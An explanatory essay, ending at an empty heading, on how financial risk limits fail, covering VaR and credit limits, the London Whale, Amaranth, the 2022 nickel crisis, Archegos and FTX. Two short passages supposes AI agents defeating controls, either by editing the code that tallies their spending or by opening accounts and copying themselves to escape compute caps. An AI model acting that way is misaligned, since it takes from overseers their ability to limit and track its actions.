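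### Larger losses from cautious investors

A VaR limit can make extreme losses worse even if the investor dislikes them. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies an investor with an ordinary concave utility function. The limit caps the probability that the investor's final wealth falls below a set floor at α.

The best strategy divides the possible outcomes into three groups. In good outcomes, the investor's wealth rises and falls with the market. In middling outcomes, the investor has bought just enough protection to end at the floor. In the worst outcomes, which have a total probability of α, the investor has no protection, because protection costs most there and the VaR limit doesn't require it.

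To pay for protection in the middling outcomes, the investor accepts less wealth in both the good and the worst outcomes, and so loses more in a crash than they would have without a limit.

Basak and Shapiro suggest limiting the expected size of losses instead. In their model this reduces losses in the worst outcomes, and they calculate that expected losses under a VaR limit may be several times larger. Their remedy resembles expected shortfall, which Armstrong and Brigo found useless against a different kind of trader. The results differ mostly because Basak and Shapiro's investor already wants to avoid a catastrophic loss, while Armstrong and Brigo's trader has limited liability and doesn't mind making such a loss bigger.

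The result also depends on how prices move. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps to the market, they found that the investor moved towards insuring against all large losses, which eased the problem.

Nobody in these models lies or breaks a rule. A program that maximised expected utility under a VaR limit would choose the same portfolio by solving the problem its owner set.

### Limits that do bind

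One fix is to measure losses with a convex function, so that a loss ten times as large counts for more than ten times as much. For example, a bank could cap the expected square of the loss and count gains as zero, so that premiums can't offset large losses. For the contract above, this measure is about *pL*², which grows a hundredfold when *L* grows tenfold.

Suppose the bank caps the trader's expected squared loss at that of a sure $1 million loss. With *p* at 0.001% and a premium of 0.2%, the trader can sell contracts with a total payout of at most $317 million. Armstrong and Brigo prove that in a market with finitely many assets and proportional prices, limits of this type fail only if there is a true arbitrage, a chance to make money at no cost and with no risk of loss.

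Someone still has to estimate *p*. If the bank's model underestimates the disaster's probability by a factor of 100, the trader can sell ten times as much. If the model leaves the disaster out, this limit doesn't restrict the contract at all.

The other fix is to check the limit throughout the trading period. The negative results above concern a *static* limit, which the firm applies once to the distribution of final profits and losses. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, consider a risk manager who recalculates VaR or expected shortfall at every moment, assuming that the trader will keep the current holding for a short period, such as a day. The trader in their main model can hold only a share and a riskless asset.

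Such a trader can still try to reproduce the disaster contract's payoff by buying and selling the share. But if the share price is near the level that triggers the payout and little time remains, this takes an enormous holding. The continuous limit prevents a holding that large because the measured risk rises in proportion to the amount invested.

The limit binds if the absolute value of the share's Sharpe ratio is below a threshold. With an interest rate of zero, the threshold for 99% expected shortfall is 2.67/√Δ, where Δ is the length in years of the period over which the manager measures risk. If that period is one trading day, the threshold is an annual Sharpe ratio of about 42, far higher than any ordinary share's. The size of the limit doesn't affect the threshold, but it determines how much the trader can invest when the limit binds.

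Armstrong and colleagues also show that, for a trader in shares, an effective statistical limit of this kind is equivalent to a much simpler limit on notional, the amount invested in the share, long or short.

The limit still has to be set at a sensible level. In one simulation, the trader took the largest permitted position whenever the portfolio's value was negative. A small risk limit left a cautious manager slightly better off than no trading. Once the limit exceeded about 130% of the starting capital, the manager would have preferred no trading.

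The repair fails if the trader can also trade derivatives freely. The trader sells a disaster contract that fits within the expected-shortfall limit. If the market falls and measured risk approaches the limit, the trader replaces the contract with one on a rarer event. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, in the Black–Scholes model, a trader with limited liability can keep doing this and reach almost any achievable level of expected utility while always satisfying the limit. They suggest utility-based limits or stress tests for derivatives traders. A firm could also restrict which derivatives its traders may sell.

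### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had several limits, checked them often and still lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The loss came from *credit derivatives*, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were large enough to disturb the whole market, and the press called the trader behind them the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the case in detail and draws on nearly 90,000 documents.

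The trades came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of excess deposits. Its credit portfolio, which the bank described as a hedge, grew from $4 billion of net notional to $51 billion during 2011. In December the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that determines how much capital a bank needs. The usual way to do this is to sell risky positions, but the traders bought more positions that were supposed to offset the existing ones. By the end of March 2012 the portfolio had reached $157 billion.

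The office had five kinds of limit or warning level, covering VaR, the loss from a very small rise in *credit spreads* (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay), the loss from a 10% rise in spreads, stress losses, and actual losses over a set period. The portfolio exceeded all five in the first three months of 2012. By the end of April, the office had more than 330 breaches on record. Its exposure to a small rise in spreads was twice the limit in January and more than eleven times the limit by mid-April. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits.

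Another measure estimated how much the portfolio could lose in a very bad year. In February it came to $6.3 billion, and a risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". It almost matched the final loss, though partly by coincidence, since the traders bought another $40 billion of positions in March. The estimate was still a much better warning than the office's VaR.

VaR exceeded the office's limit of $95 million in mid-January and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The bank raised the limit temporarily while the office hurried to finish a new model. On 27 January, the new model's first day, the office was back within its limit without having sold anything, because the new model put VaR at $66 million instead of the old model's $132 million.

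Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, designed the new model. It was the first VaR model he had designed. The executive in charge of the portfolio's trading had asked for it and pressed him to finish quickly. In December the same executive had sent the head of the office a plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, more than half of it through changes to models.

Hagan also ran the model, entering data into spreadsheets by hand every day. The model contained an unapproved component and a calculation error that probably halved its estimate of volatility. The bank skipped its usual step of running the old and new models side by side for several months. It went back to the old model in May.

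### Who controls the measure

Replacing VaR with expected shortfall would have helped JPMorgan little, because the bank already calculated VaR as an average of large losses, based on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. The old model was also useful as a warning. By 6 April it produced a VaR of $192 million for the office, twice the limit, while the new model produced $68 million.

JPMorgan's investment bank had limits on the size of positions in the same instruments, but the Chief Investment Office had none. A size limit would have revealed the portfolio's growth, and no new VaR model could have hidden it. Even so, the bank had ignored hundreds of breaches of other limits and might have ignored breaches of a size limit too.

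The VaR limit seems to have restrained the traders for a while. Bruno Iksil, the portfolio's head trader, wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR and risk-weighted assets had kept the portfolio from being "long risk enough". After the model changed, he bought many more long positions. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the portfolio could not have tripled without the new model. That conclusion is probably too strong, because managers readily tolerated breaches of the other limits, but Iksil's remark is good evidence that control over the model mattered.

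The old model may well have been too cautious, which was a respectable argument for changing it. If it had been accurate, the bank would have lost more than its 95% VaR on about one day in 20, but according to Hagan it had not done so once in the previous year. However, people who wanted to take more risk were in a poor position to judge whether the model was too cautious. An independent team could have built and tested the replacement while the old model stayed in force until the tests were complete.

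The bank also needed to lower the limit when it changed the model. The new model halved the measured risk, so an equally strict limit would have been about $47.5 million instead of $95 million. Some staff recommended $70 million, but the bank didn't adopt it. Even that would have been too high, because the measured risk of the portfolio that had broken the old limit was now $66 million.

A limit on losses also can't work properly if a trader decides how large the reported losses are. As losses grew, the traders in this case stopped valuing their positions at the midpoint of market prices and chose more favourable prices. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, compared with $593 million at midpoint prices.

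Formally independent oversight wasn't enough to stop the trading. A group outside the Chief Investment Office approved the VaR model despite knowing about the model's operational problems. The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received reports of the breaches and copies of emails about the new model, but asked no questions at the time. The traders stopped only on 23 March, when the head of their own office ordered them to. Someone outside the office needed both the authority to halt the trading and the willingness to use it.

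These problems are separate from the one in Armstrong and Brigo's theorems. A utility-based limit would handle the disaster contract better than expected shortfall does, but a trader who controls the probability model can defeat either. An AI agent could defeat its limit in the same way if it could edit the program that adds up its spending.

Société Générale, a French bank, lost €4.9 billion in 2008 because a trader could falsify the positions that his limit covered. Jérôme Kerviel's desk had a limit of €125 million on its net position, and *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal investigation, found that his manager had checked this limit properly. But Kerviel had entered fictitious trades that appeared to offset his real positions, which reached €49 billion in January 2008. The investigators found 947 such trades, which he cancelled before they led to any confirmation or payment. According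 to Mediapart, he said that his superiors knew about his excesses, which they denied. *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* reported that the bank did not monitor gross positions or cancelled trades. A gross limit would have helped, because a false offsetting trade makes the gross position larger. Checking the positions against the exchanges' records would have exposed the false trades.

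## Position limits: capping one party's share of a market

JPMorgan and Société Générale set their limits to protect themselves from their own traders. Exchanges and regulators limit positions because someone who holds a big enough share of a market can move the price that everyone else pays, and the trader's own firm may benefit. India's caps on index options are partly meant to prevent this. The danger is easiest to see in commodities, because the supply of grain, gas or metal on a given day is limited.

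Most traders in commodity futures never handle the commodity, because they close their positions before the contract expires by making the opposite trade. But in a *physically settled* contract, anyone still short at expiry has to deliver. Suppose warehouses hold enough copper for 1,000 contracts and one trader has bought 1,500. The sellers can't all deliver, so some must buy back contracts from that trader, who can set the price. Traders call this a *corner*.

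LME (2023), a review of the March 2022 nickel crisis by the consultancy Oliver Wyman for the London Metal Exchange (LME), compares the crisis with earlier cases, including an attempted corner in soybeans in 1989. Ferruzzi, an Italian soybean processor, bought large physical stocks and built up a position of 23 million bushels for July delivery, 40% of the open contracts. The Chicago exchange ordered every trader to cut their position to no more than 1 million bushels. Prices fell 5% in two days, and Ferruzzi suffered serious losses. Position limits are meant to make such emergency orders unnecessary.

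### Setting the number in the US

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, sets federal position limits. Its current rule, *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), covers 25 physical commodities in the *spot month*, the period just before delivery, when a corner is most dangerous.

The calculation starts from *deliverable supply*, the amount of the commodity that meets the contract's standards and could reach the delivery points in time. According to the regulation's text on FindLaw, exchanges estimate this amount and the CFTC then sets a limit for each commodity. *CFTC Position Limits Changes Part 2*, a guide from the compliance-software company FundApps, puts every federal spot-month limit at or below 25% of estimated deliverable supply. If 40,000 contracts' worth of a metal were deliverable, a trader could hold at most 10,000 contracts.

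Cash-settled contracts count separately, and traders can't net them against physically settled ones. Otherwise a trader could buy 20,000 physically settled contracts, sell 20,000 cash-settled ones, have a net position of zero and still corner the market in the metal.

Further from delivery, sellers have time to find more supply, so regulators have usually worked from *open interest*, the number of contracts outstanding. A CFTC rule from 2011, still printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), allowed a trader 10% of the first 25,000 contracts and 2.5% of the rest. With open interest of 100,000, the limit would have been

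10% × 25,000 + 2.5% × 75,000 = 4,375 contracts.

A trader could hold 10% of a small market but only about 4% of a larger one. Energy Risk's *CFTC proposes 'unassailable' position limits rule* reported that a federal judge had rejected the 2011 rule and that the CFTC proposed a new version in November 2013, covering 28 commodities. The rule that finally took effect is narrower. Outside the spot month, it limits only nine agricultural contracts, according to the CFTC's May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review*.

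For natural gas, oil and metals, exchanges decide what applies outside the spot month. The CFTC's guidance on setting a level gives several yardsticks, including 10% of average open interest and a flat 5,000 contracts (copy checked by CustomsMobile in September 2026). Exchanges also limit products outside the 25 under federal limits. For example, CME Group (2026) announced new spot-month limits for futures on Ether, a cryptocurrency, starting with the March 2026 contract.

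### Accountability levels, hedgers and common owners

An exchange can also set an *accountability level*. If a trader exceeds it, the exchange can ask for an explanation and, if it isn't satisfied, order the trader to cut the position. In 2006 the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) used both fixed limits and accountability levels for natural gas. During the last three days of trading in a contract, it had a fixed limit of 1,000 contracts, net. Before those three days, it had only accountability levels of 12,000 contracts in any one month and 12,000 across all months.

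This arrangement leaves room for judgement. A position of 12,000 contracts matters much more in a market of 20,000 contracts close to expiry than in a market of 100,000 with months to go. The strength of the control also depends on the exchange's willingness to act.

Limits need an exception for *hedgers*, who trade to reduce a risk they already have. A gas producer with 5,000 contracts' worth of gas to sell next winter can sell futures now to fix the price. If prices rise, the producer loses on the futures and gains on the gas. A limit of 1,000 contracts would leave most of the gas exposed to price changes, so the CFTC exempts *bona fide hedges*. The 2021 rule added a quicker way to recognise hedges that don't fit the standard list.

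Limits also need a rule about who counts as one trader. Without it, the owner of three companies could control 2,700 contracts under a limit of 1,000 by holding 900 in each. The CFTC therefore requires traders to add up positions under common ownership or control, with exemptions. How much ownership should count is disputed. *CFTC Modifies Position Limit Aggregation Proposal*, by Foley and Brady, describes a 2013 proposal under which a company that owned between 10% and 50% of another would have to count the other's positions unless it filed a notice showing that it met certain conditions. At 50% or more, it would need the CFTC's approval to leave them out. Investment firms with many subsidiaries wanted looser conditions, and their trade groups called the proposed criteria "unduly restrictive", according to *Asset managers push CFTC for more relief on position limits*.

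The CFTC adopted its aggregation rule in 2016, but firms still don't file the reports it calls for. Since the rule took effect, the agency's staff have issued a series of *no-action* letters promising not to seek enforcement of these requirements. The CFTC describes its estimates of the paperwork involved as "hypothetical".

### Amaranth, 2006

Amaranth Advisors was an $8 billion hedge fund that bet heavily on US natural gas. It mostly bought gas for winter delivery and sold gas for delivery in other months, so it gained when the gap between the two prices widened. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) reconstructs Amaranth's trading from the records of NYMEX and its rival, the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE). At its peak, Amaranth held about 100,000 contracts for a single month, equal to 5% of annual US gas use. A one-cent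 price move changed the value of that position by $10 million.

NYMEX noticed early that Amaranth was exceeding its accountability levels, which happened in almost every month of 2006, and usually responded by raising the levels. It also sent Amaranth two warning letters about the fixed limit that applies near expiry. The first concerned a position of 3,646 contracts in February, when Amaranth's limit was 2,500. The ordinary limit was 1,000, but Amaranth had a hedging exemption.

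Part of the trouble was how NYMEX measured Amaranth's share. In June, Amaranth held 46% of the open futures for August. When NYMEX included options and *swaps* (contracts that pay the difference between a fixed price and a later market price), the share was only 22%, and NYMEX let the position stand.

NYMEX also couldn't see what Amaranth held on ICE, where traders used swaps that served the same purpose as NYMEX futures. Its records could therefore understate or overstate a trader's total position. On 24 July, they showed Amaranth with a short position of about 54,000 contracts for September, but the total on both exchanges was about 71,000. For October, they showed a long position of 24,000 contracts, which a short position on ICE almost entirely cancelled.

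On 8 August NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its September position, which was about 45% of the open futures. Amaranth began moving it into October futures, and by 10 August it held 63% of the October futures. NYMEX ordered it to reduce its October position as well. By 11 August its September share on NYMEX was down to 29%, which NYMEX called comfortable.

But Amaranth was rebuilding the position on ICE, which had no limits. A 2000 law exempted electronic energy exchanges from most oversight, in a clause known as the Enron loophole because Enron had asked for it. Brian Hunter, the fund's lead energy trader, had written in April that on ICE "there are no expiration limits like Nymex clearing". When the September contract expired on 29 August, Amaranth was short almost 105,000 contracts across the two exchanges, far more than before NYMEX's order.

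Then the winter prices fell. Amaranth lost more than $2 billion in about three weeks and had to liquidate the whole fund.

In February 2007 NYMEX began requiring traders who wanted an exemption from its expiry limit to disclose positions they held elsewhere. It received only two applications in the first few months, and the policy didn't apply to accountability levels. Congress narrowed the loophole in 2008 by giving the CFTC power over electronic contracts that play a significant part in setting prices. But federal limits still don't cover gas outside the spot month, and much of Amaranth's position was in gas for delivery many months ahead.

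### Nickel, 2022

The London Metal Exchange had a limit that covered contracts made on and off the exchange, but it was too high to matter. In early 2022 several companies had large short positions in nickel, mostly described as hedges. Four of them were each short between 13,000 and 24,000 lots of six tonnes. The largest position was about 144,000 tonnes, while the exchange's warehouses held about 80,000. Home (2023) puts these four companies, along with one financial firm on the buying side, at the centre of the crisis that followed.

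UK rules allowed a nickel position of up to 25,150 lots (about 151,000 tonnes) in the spot month and 80,200 lots in other months. Under the US standard of a quarter of deliverable supply, a spot-month limit that high would require about 600,000 tonnes of deliverable nickel. The limit for other months was about a sixth of the world's annual nickel use. None of the largest positions broke either limit.

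The LME also had an accountability level of 6,000 lots, and five of its ten largest short holders were above it. The exchange asked questions when a trader's position for a single delivery date exceeded the level, but did not routinely do so when only the trader's total position exceeded it. It was looking for corners, which depend on a particular date, and paid less attention to large positions spread over many dates.

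Much of the exposure was also hidden from the LME. Companies had sold nickel *over the counter* (OTC), in private contracts with banks and brokers that were members of the exchange. Of the ten largest short positions, three were entirely OTC and five were partly OTC. One company had spread its position across twelve members. The members usually hedged by selling on the exchange, where these sales appeared as the members' own positions. When LME staff did look at a big holder, they sometimes mistook its position on the exchange for its total position.

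After Russia invaded Ukraine, traders feared that sanctions would cut off Russian nickel, and the price rose. Holders of short positions had to pay more margin, and some bought nickel to close their positions, which raised the price further. Traders call this a *short squeeze*. When clients missed payments on over-the-counter contracts, the London Metal Exchange (LME) members dealing with them bought nickel on the exchange to protect themselves. Two of these clients missed more than $2 billion in payments between them. Between 4 and 8 March, the price rose from about $27,000 a tonne to more than $101,000. The LME stopped nickel trading on the morning of 8 March, cancelled that day's trades and kept the market closed for eight days.

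The *Final Notice* (2025) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says the largest driver of the price swings was the interaction between over-the-counter trades and the exchange. The FCA fined the London Metal Exchange £9.2 million for weaknesses in its separate controls on sudden price moves.

### The UK's new limits

Since September 2022 the LME has required members to report their OTC positions weekly, with counterparty names, and has counted those positions towards its accountability levels. The FCA's *PS25/1* (2025) made a larger change by giving exchanges responsibility for setting and enforcing position limits from 6 July 2026. The regime covers 14 critical contracts, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Financial Conduct Authority policy statement on reforming commodity derivatives regulatory framework* (2025).

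Under the plans the LME explained in December 2025, each limit applies separately to the company that holds the position and to its whole corporate group. Traders must watch their positions throughout the day and report any breach at once, because the exchange's monitoring relies on figures members send a day later. The limit therefore can't stop a breach before it happens, as a check on each order could.

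The LME's *Decision Notice* (2026) lets hedgers apply for exemptions, each with its own ceiling. From January 2027, an exempt company that isn't a member must sign a contract with the exchange, so that the LME can order it to cut its position without going through a broker. The LME's *Commodity Position Reports and End Client Reporting* (2026) explains how the exchange expects members to identify the client at the end of the chain. Accountability levels became "accountability thresholds" under the new regime. A month earlier, the LME's *Policy Relating to Position Management Arrangements Update to Accountability Levels* (2026) had raised the level for tin from 500 lots to 600.

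The LME also has lending rules, which require a trader with 50% or more of a position close to delivery to lend to others at set prices. The rules limit what the trader can charge those who are short, without capping its position. In June 2025 the exchange temporarily extended these rules to positions across the nearest month, and in October it proposed making the extension permanent.

### Do limits make markets calmer?

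The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations analysed millions of transactions and compared Amaranth's trades with price changes. On 31 July 2006, the gap between the prices of gas for March and April 2007 jumped, and Amaranth accounted for 68% of NYMEX futures trading in each of those contracts. This is good evidence that one trader's size can move prices. It doesn't show how much less volatile prices would have been under a limit, since there was no similar market with a limit for comparison. The subcommittee also couldn't determine how much of the late-August fall in the September contract Amaranth caused, because the price of physical gas was falling too.

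Some observers instead concluded from the Amaranth case that a reckless fund had failed without bringing down the market. Giberson, in *Amaranth Autopsy*, reads the Senate report mainly as the story of a fund that took chances and got lucky in 2005. The subcommittee, however, argued that utilities had bought winter gas at inflated prices and passed the cost on to their customers. If so, the fund collapsed too late to protect those customers.

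Critics of limits worry most about *liquidity*, the ease of trading without moving the price. A producer who wants to sell futures needs someone to buy them, often a speculator, and a cap on speculators may leave fewer buyers. In the LME's consultation, one respondent argued that the new limits would cover routine hedging and work for clients, and so reduce liquidity. Others thought smaller companies might trade less because they found the exemption process too burdensome. Most respondents still considered the proposed levels reasonable.

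The nickel crisis supports arguments both for and against position limits. Lower limits would have kept the short positions smaller. But the price also rose so fast because hardly anyone was willing to sell. Even above $100,000 a tonne, financial firms sold only about 100 lots to take profits. Oliver Wyman's review for the LME found several other causes that a position limit wouldn't fix, including weak price controls and a shortage of varied participants. It also found that two of the short positions were especially large relative to their owners' financial resources, which a limit set in lots doesn't take into account.

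The two cases are more informative about what makes a limit fail. NYMEX's order reduced Amaranth's position on NYMEX, so the exchange had enough authority over its own market, but it could not see positions in the other market and had no power there. The UK nickel limit formally covered both kinds of contract, but no one with the power to act had added up the positions.

### One party, every venue

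A cap on one party's share of a shared resource has to apply to the party's total, so someone must know which accounts belong together and see everywhere the party operates. A loss limit inside a bank is easier in this respect because the bank at least knows who its traders are.

A cap on an AI developer's computing power would have the same two requirements. A developer could rent processors from four cloud companies through four subsidiaries, and each cloud company would see only a quarter of the total. If one of them enforced a cap, the developer could move the work to another, as Amaranth did. AI agents add another difficulty, because an agent that can open accounts or start copies of itself has no shareholders to trace. The closest equivalent to the LME's new rules would require every provider to report who ultimately controls the work it runs, and give one body the power to add up the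 reports and order a reduction at any provider. Banks face a similar problem when a customer borrows from several of them at once.

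## Credit limits: capping what one party can owe

Banks also limit how much each customer may come to owe them, to protect their own money. They usually hold *collateral*, which is cash or securities they can keep or sell if the customer doesn't pay. How well the limit works then depends on how much the collateral would be worth at that point.

### A margin call

Suppose a fund has $20 million and wants to own $100 million of one company's shares. A broker lends it the other $80 million and holds the shares as collateral. The fund's $20 million is its *initial margin*, which absorbs losses before the broker does. The broker's *current exposure* is what it would lose if the fund defaulted today and the collateral sold at its market price:

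current exposure = max(*D* − *C*, 0),

where *D* is the debt and *C* the value of the collateral. With a debt of $80 million and shares worth $100 million, it is zero.

Now the shares fall by 10%, to $90 million, and the fund's stake shrinks to $10 million. If the broker requires a stake of 20% at all times, the fund needs $18 million, so the broker makes a *margin call* for $8 million. If the fund can't pay, the broker *liquidates* the position, which means it sells the shares, keeps the $80 million it is owed and returns anything left over.

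If the shares sell for $90 million, the broker loses nothing. But the price is already falling, and selling such a large block may push it down further. If the broker raises only $75 million, it loses $5 million. It loses money whenever the shares sell for more than about 11% below their price at the time of the call.

Current exposure was still zero when the broker made the call, so a limit on it would have given no warning. Banks therefore also limit *potential future exposure* (PFE), the amount that exposure at a future date should stay within, with a stated probability such as 95% or 99%. It resembles value at risk but measures what a customer might owe. For a customer that posts margin, a bank simulates many possible price changes and works out the shortfall that would build up during the *margin period of risk*, the time between the last margin payment and the end of the sale.

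Suppose the shares in the example have a daily volatility of 2% and the broker needs five days to sell them. If returns are normally distributed, the shares have a 1% chance of falling by more than 10.4% in that time. The fund's remaining stake covers a fall of 11.1%, so even the 99% PFE is zero.

The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), a set of guidelines for banks, warns that PFE is often zero or negligible for customers who post margin. Banks set initial margin to cover nearly every loss over the margin period of risk, and PFE leaves out the few losses that exceed the margin. Standard models also tend to treat a customer's default as unrelated to a fall in the shares it holds, although such a fall is the most likely cause of default for a heavily indebted fund. This link is known as *wrong-way risk*.

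A stress test is more informative here. If the shares fell 30% from their original price before the fund could add margin, the broker would be $10 million short.

### Margin that doesn't keep up

A fund can sign a *total return swap* with a bank instead of borrowing to buy shares. The bank pays the fund any rise in the shares' price, and the fund pays the bank interest plus any fall. The bank usually buys the shares, so its gains and losses on them cancel those on the swap. The fund still posts initial margin. As the price changes, the losing side also posts *variation margin* to cover what it now owes on the swap.

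Initial margin can be *dynamic*, meaning the bank recalculates it as the position changes, or *static*, meaning the dollar amount stays the same. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), commissioned by a special committee of the bank's board, illustrates the difference with a client who posts $5,000 against $25,000 of shares. If the shares rise to $30,000, the bank owes the client $5,000 of variation margin. Under static margin, the initial margin is still $5,000, which is now 16.7% of the position instead of 20%. The client can also use the $5,000 gain as margin for new swaps. Rising prices can therefore lead to larger positions with less protection for the bank.

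### Archegos, 2021

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one swap client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted in March 2021. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, in a small number of companies.

Until 2019, Archegos posted margin of about 20% on its swaps with Credit Suisse, and the swaps never breached the bank's limit on potential future exposure (PFE). Archegos then asked for better terms, saying that a competitor offered them, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5%, with static margin. At the time, the swaps were mostly bets on falling prices and partly offset shares that Archegos had bought through another part of the bank. Credit Suisse calculated that the combined margin was almost three times its exposure in a severe crash.

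In early 2020 Archegos began betting on rising prices, so its positions no longer offset each other, but its margin stayed low. By September its margin on the swaps averaged 5.9%. Archegos and the bank had agreed on extra margin for holdings larger than two days' trading volume in a share, but the bank never charged it.

Credit Suisse had a limit on Archegos's potential future exposure (PFE) at the 95% confidence level. It also had a limit on Archegos's stress exposure, which was the amount the bank would lose beyond the margin it held if share prices fell by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones. Archegos exceeded both limits for long periods.

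| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | PFE | $203m | $20m |
| 22 July 2020 | Stress, severe scenario | $828m | $250m |
| 24 August 2020 | PFE | $528m | $20m |
| 29 September 2020 | Stress, milder scenario | $395m | $250m |
| 17 February 2021 | PFE | $550m | $50m |
| 5 March 2021 | PFE | $0.2m | $50m |

The September figure is lower partly because the bank had switched to a scenario with falls of 20% and 30%. The business that served Archegos had proposed the switch when Archegos was far over its limit, and the independent credit risk department agreed. Early in 2021 that department lowered Archegos's credit rating and, in the same review, raised its PFE limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guideline for the new rating was $10 million.

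For 169 days, the bank's records listed the PFE breach as needing correction. Staff distrusted the figure because the bank had changed its PFE model in January 2020, and some of the high numbers that followed turned out to be errors. They were right to doubt the model, but its estimates could also be far too low. Its estimate for 5 March 2021 was about $220,000, and three weeks later the bank lost 25,000 times that amount. The stress limit didn't depend on the PFE model, and Archegos exceeded that limit almost every week from July 2020.

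The stress test assumed that all shares in a region would fall together, so Archegos could reduce its measured exposure by betting against a whole market index while keeping its large bets on single companies. Credit Suisse encouraged it to do so, and Archegos added almost $1 billion of these index positions late in 2020. They offered little protection against a fall in the few companies it had bet on heavily.

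### Months of delay

People inside the bank knew about the breaches. A committee of senior managers discussed Archegos in September 2020 but set no deadline for fixing the breaches. In February 2021 the credit risk department wanted another $1 billion of margin from Archegos. The head of the business's own risk team, who had previously handled sales to Archegos, objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million instead and received $500 million.

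The same month, the bank's engineers calculated that Archegos would have to post another $3 billion if its swaps came under the dynamic margin rules that already covered its ordinary share purchases. The head of the risk team had a colleague draft gentler rules, which required about $1.3 billion, but Archegos kept putting off a decision on them.

The committee met again on 8 March and decided to ask for another $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. Between 11 and 19 March, Credit Suisse instead paid Archegos $2.4 billion of variation margin that the client had earlier left on deposit. The bank had no legal right to keep this money, but it could have demanded more initial margin at three days' notice and never did.

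In the week of 22 March, several of Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply, including the media company ViacomCBS. On 25 March Credit Suisse made margin calls of more than $2.8 billion, and Archegos couldn't pay.

Another $3 billion of margin would have covered only a little over half of Credit Suisse's loss on the same positions. But Archegos would probably have held smaller positions if it had to post that much, since the low margin was one reason it had moved so much of its trading to the bank.

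### One client, several lenders

Archegos did business with at least six other banks. On the evening of 25 March it told them that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. Credit Suisse's share had been about $27 billion two days earlier. Each bank had full records only of its own share, as with Amaranth's positions on two exchanges. Swaps like these were exempt from public reporting, and a firm that managed one family's money had to disclose less than a hedge fund.

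Credit Suisse had some indication of Archegos's total positions, because Archegos had told the bank that it held similar positions at other banks. The Basel Committee calls spreading similar positions across banks "horizontal hoarding". In February 2021 an analyst in the business's risk team warned his manager that if one of the big holdings got into trouble, "all brokers would be looking to exit simultaneously", but the manager didn't pass the warning on.

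The overlap affected not only the price of the shares but also the cash available to pay margin calls. In February Archegos said it had $6.6 billion in cash and spare margin, which gave Credit Suisse some comfort. By 25 March, margin calls from the other banks had used up its cash. Each lender might have thought that reserve would cover its own calls, but it was too small to cover the calls from all of them.

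After Archegos defaulted, each bank had a reason to sell before the others pushed prices down. Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura agreed to a coordinated sale, but Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank declined to join. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million. Goldman and Deutsche Bank reported immaterial losses. Selling early may have helped them, but margin probably mattered too. Credit Suisse held margin averaging about 9.6% across its Archegos positions, while the head of its risk team recalled that Archegos's other banks charged 15% to 20% on swaps.

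The Basel Committee reports that forecast potential future exposure for Archegos was less than a tenth of the eventual losses. It recommends adding stress tests and simple measures that need no model, such as gross notional. It also says banks that don't know what a risky client holds elsewhere should make cautious assumptions about how easily they could sell its positions.

### FTX's exempt customer

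At Credit Suisse, someone had to decide what to do about a breach. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had automated that decision. Its software sold a customer's position if the customer's margin fell below a set fraction of it. FTX promoted this feature to regulators as a way to limit risk.

According to the CFTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), FTX's software could never liquidate one customer, the trading firm Alameda Research. FTX's programmers had written this exemption into the code. South China Morning Post's *Secret FTX software change exempted Alameda from an automatic asset sell-off* dates the change to mid-2020. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder and majority owner, also owned 90% of Alameda.

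A software setting called "allow negative" also let Alameda trade without enough assets to cover its orders. The software checked that other customers had enough before it carried out theirs. Alameda had a credit limit, which it reached at least once. The CFTC alleges that Bankman-Fried then told executives to raise the limit to a level Alameda was unlikely ever to exceed, and that they set it at many tens of billions of dollars. Alameda could withdraw what it borrowed and spend it elsewhere.

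FTX let Alameda borrow up to $65 billion without collateral, according to a presentation filed in FTX's bankruptcy case and reported by Richardson (2023) in *Court Docs Reveal FTX Allowed Alameda to Borrow $65,000,000,000 for Trading*. That limit was more than four times the roughly $15 billion of assets that FTX said its platforms held in 2021.

Anyone who tested the software on an ordinary account would have found that it worked. They would have found the exemption only by reading the code or checking whether the rules applied to every account.

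But removing the exemption would not have protected all of the customers' money, because FTX's software couldn't liquidate money in bank accounts that FTX didn't control. When FTX opened, it had no bank accounts of its own for customers' deposits, so customers sent money to accounts that Alameda controlled. More than $8 billion reached Alameda this way, according to Cyprus Mail's *How a secret software change allowed FTX to use client money* (2022).

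Alameda at times owed outside lenders as much as $10 billion. Part of their collateral was FTT, a token that FTX had created. The CFTC says Alameda valued its FTT at the market price, although selling so much of it would have made the price fall sharply. FTT gave its owners discounts on FTX's trading fees, so it was also likely to lose most of its value if FTX failed, which was when the lenders would need it. When lenders demanded repayment in May and June 2022, Alameda repaid them with several billion dollars of FTX customers' assets.

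### Who bears the loss

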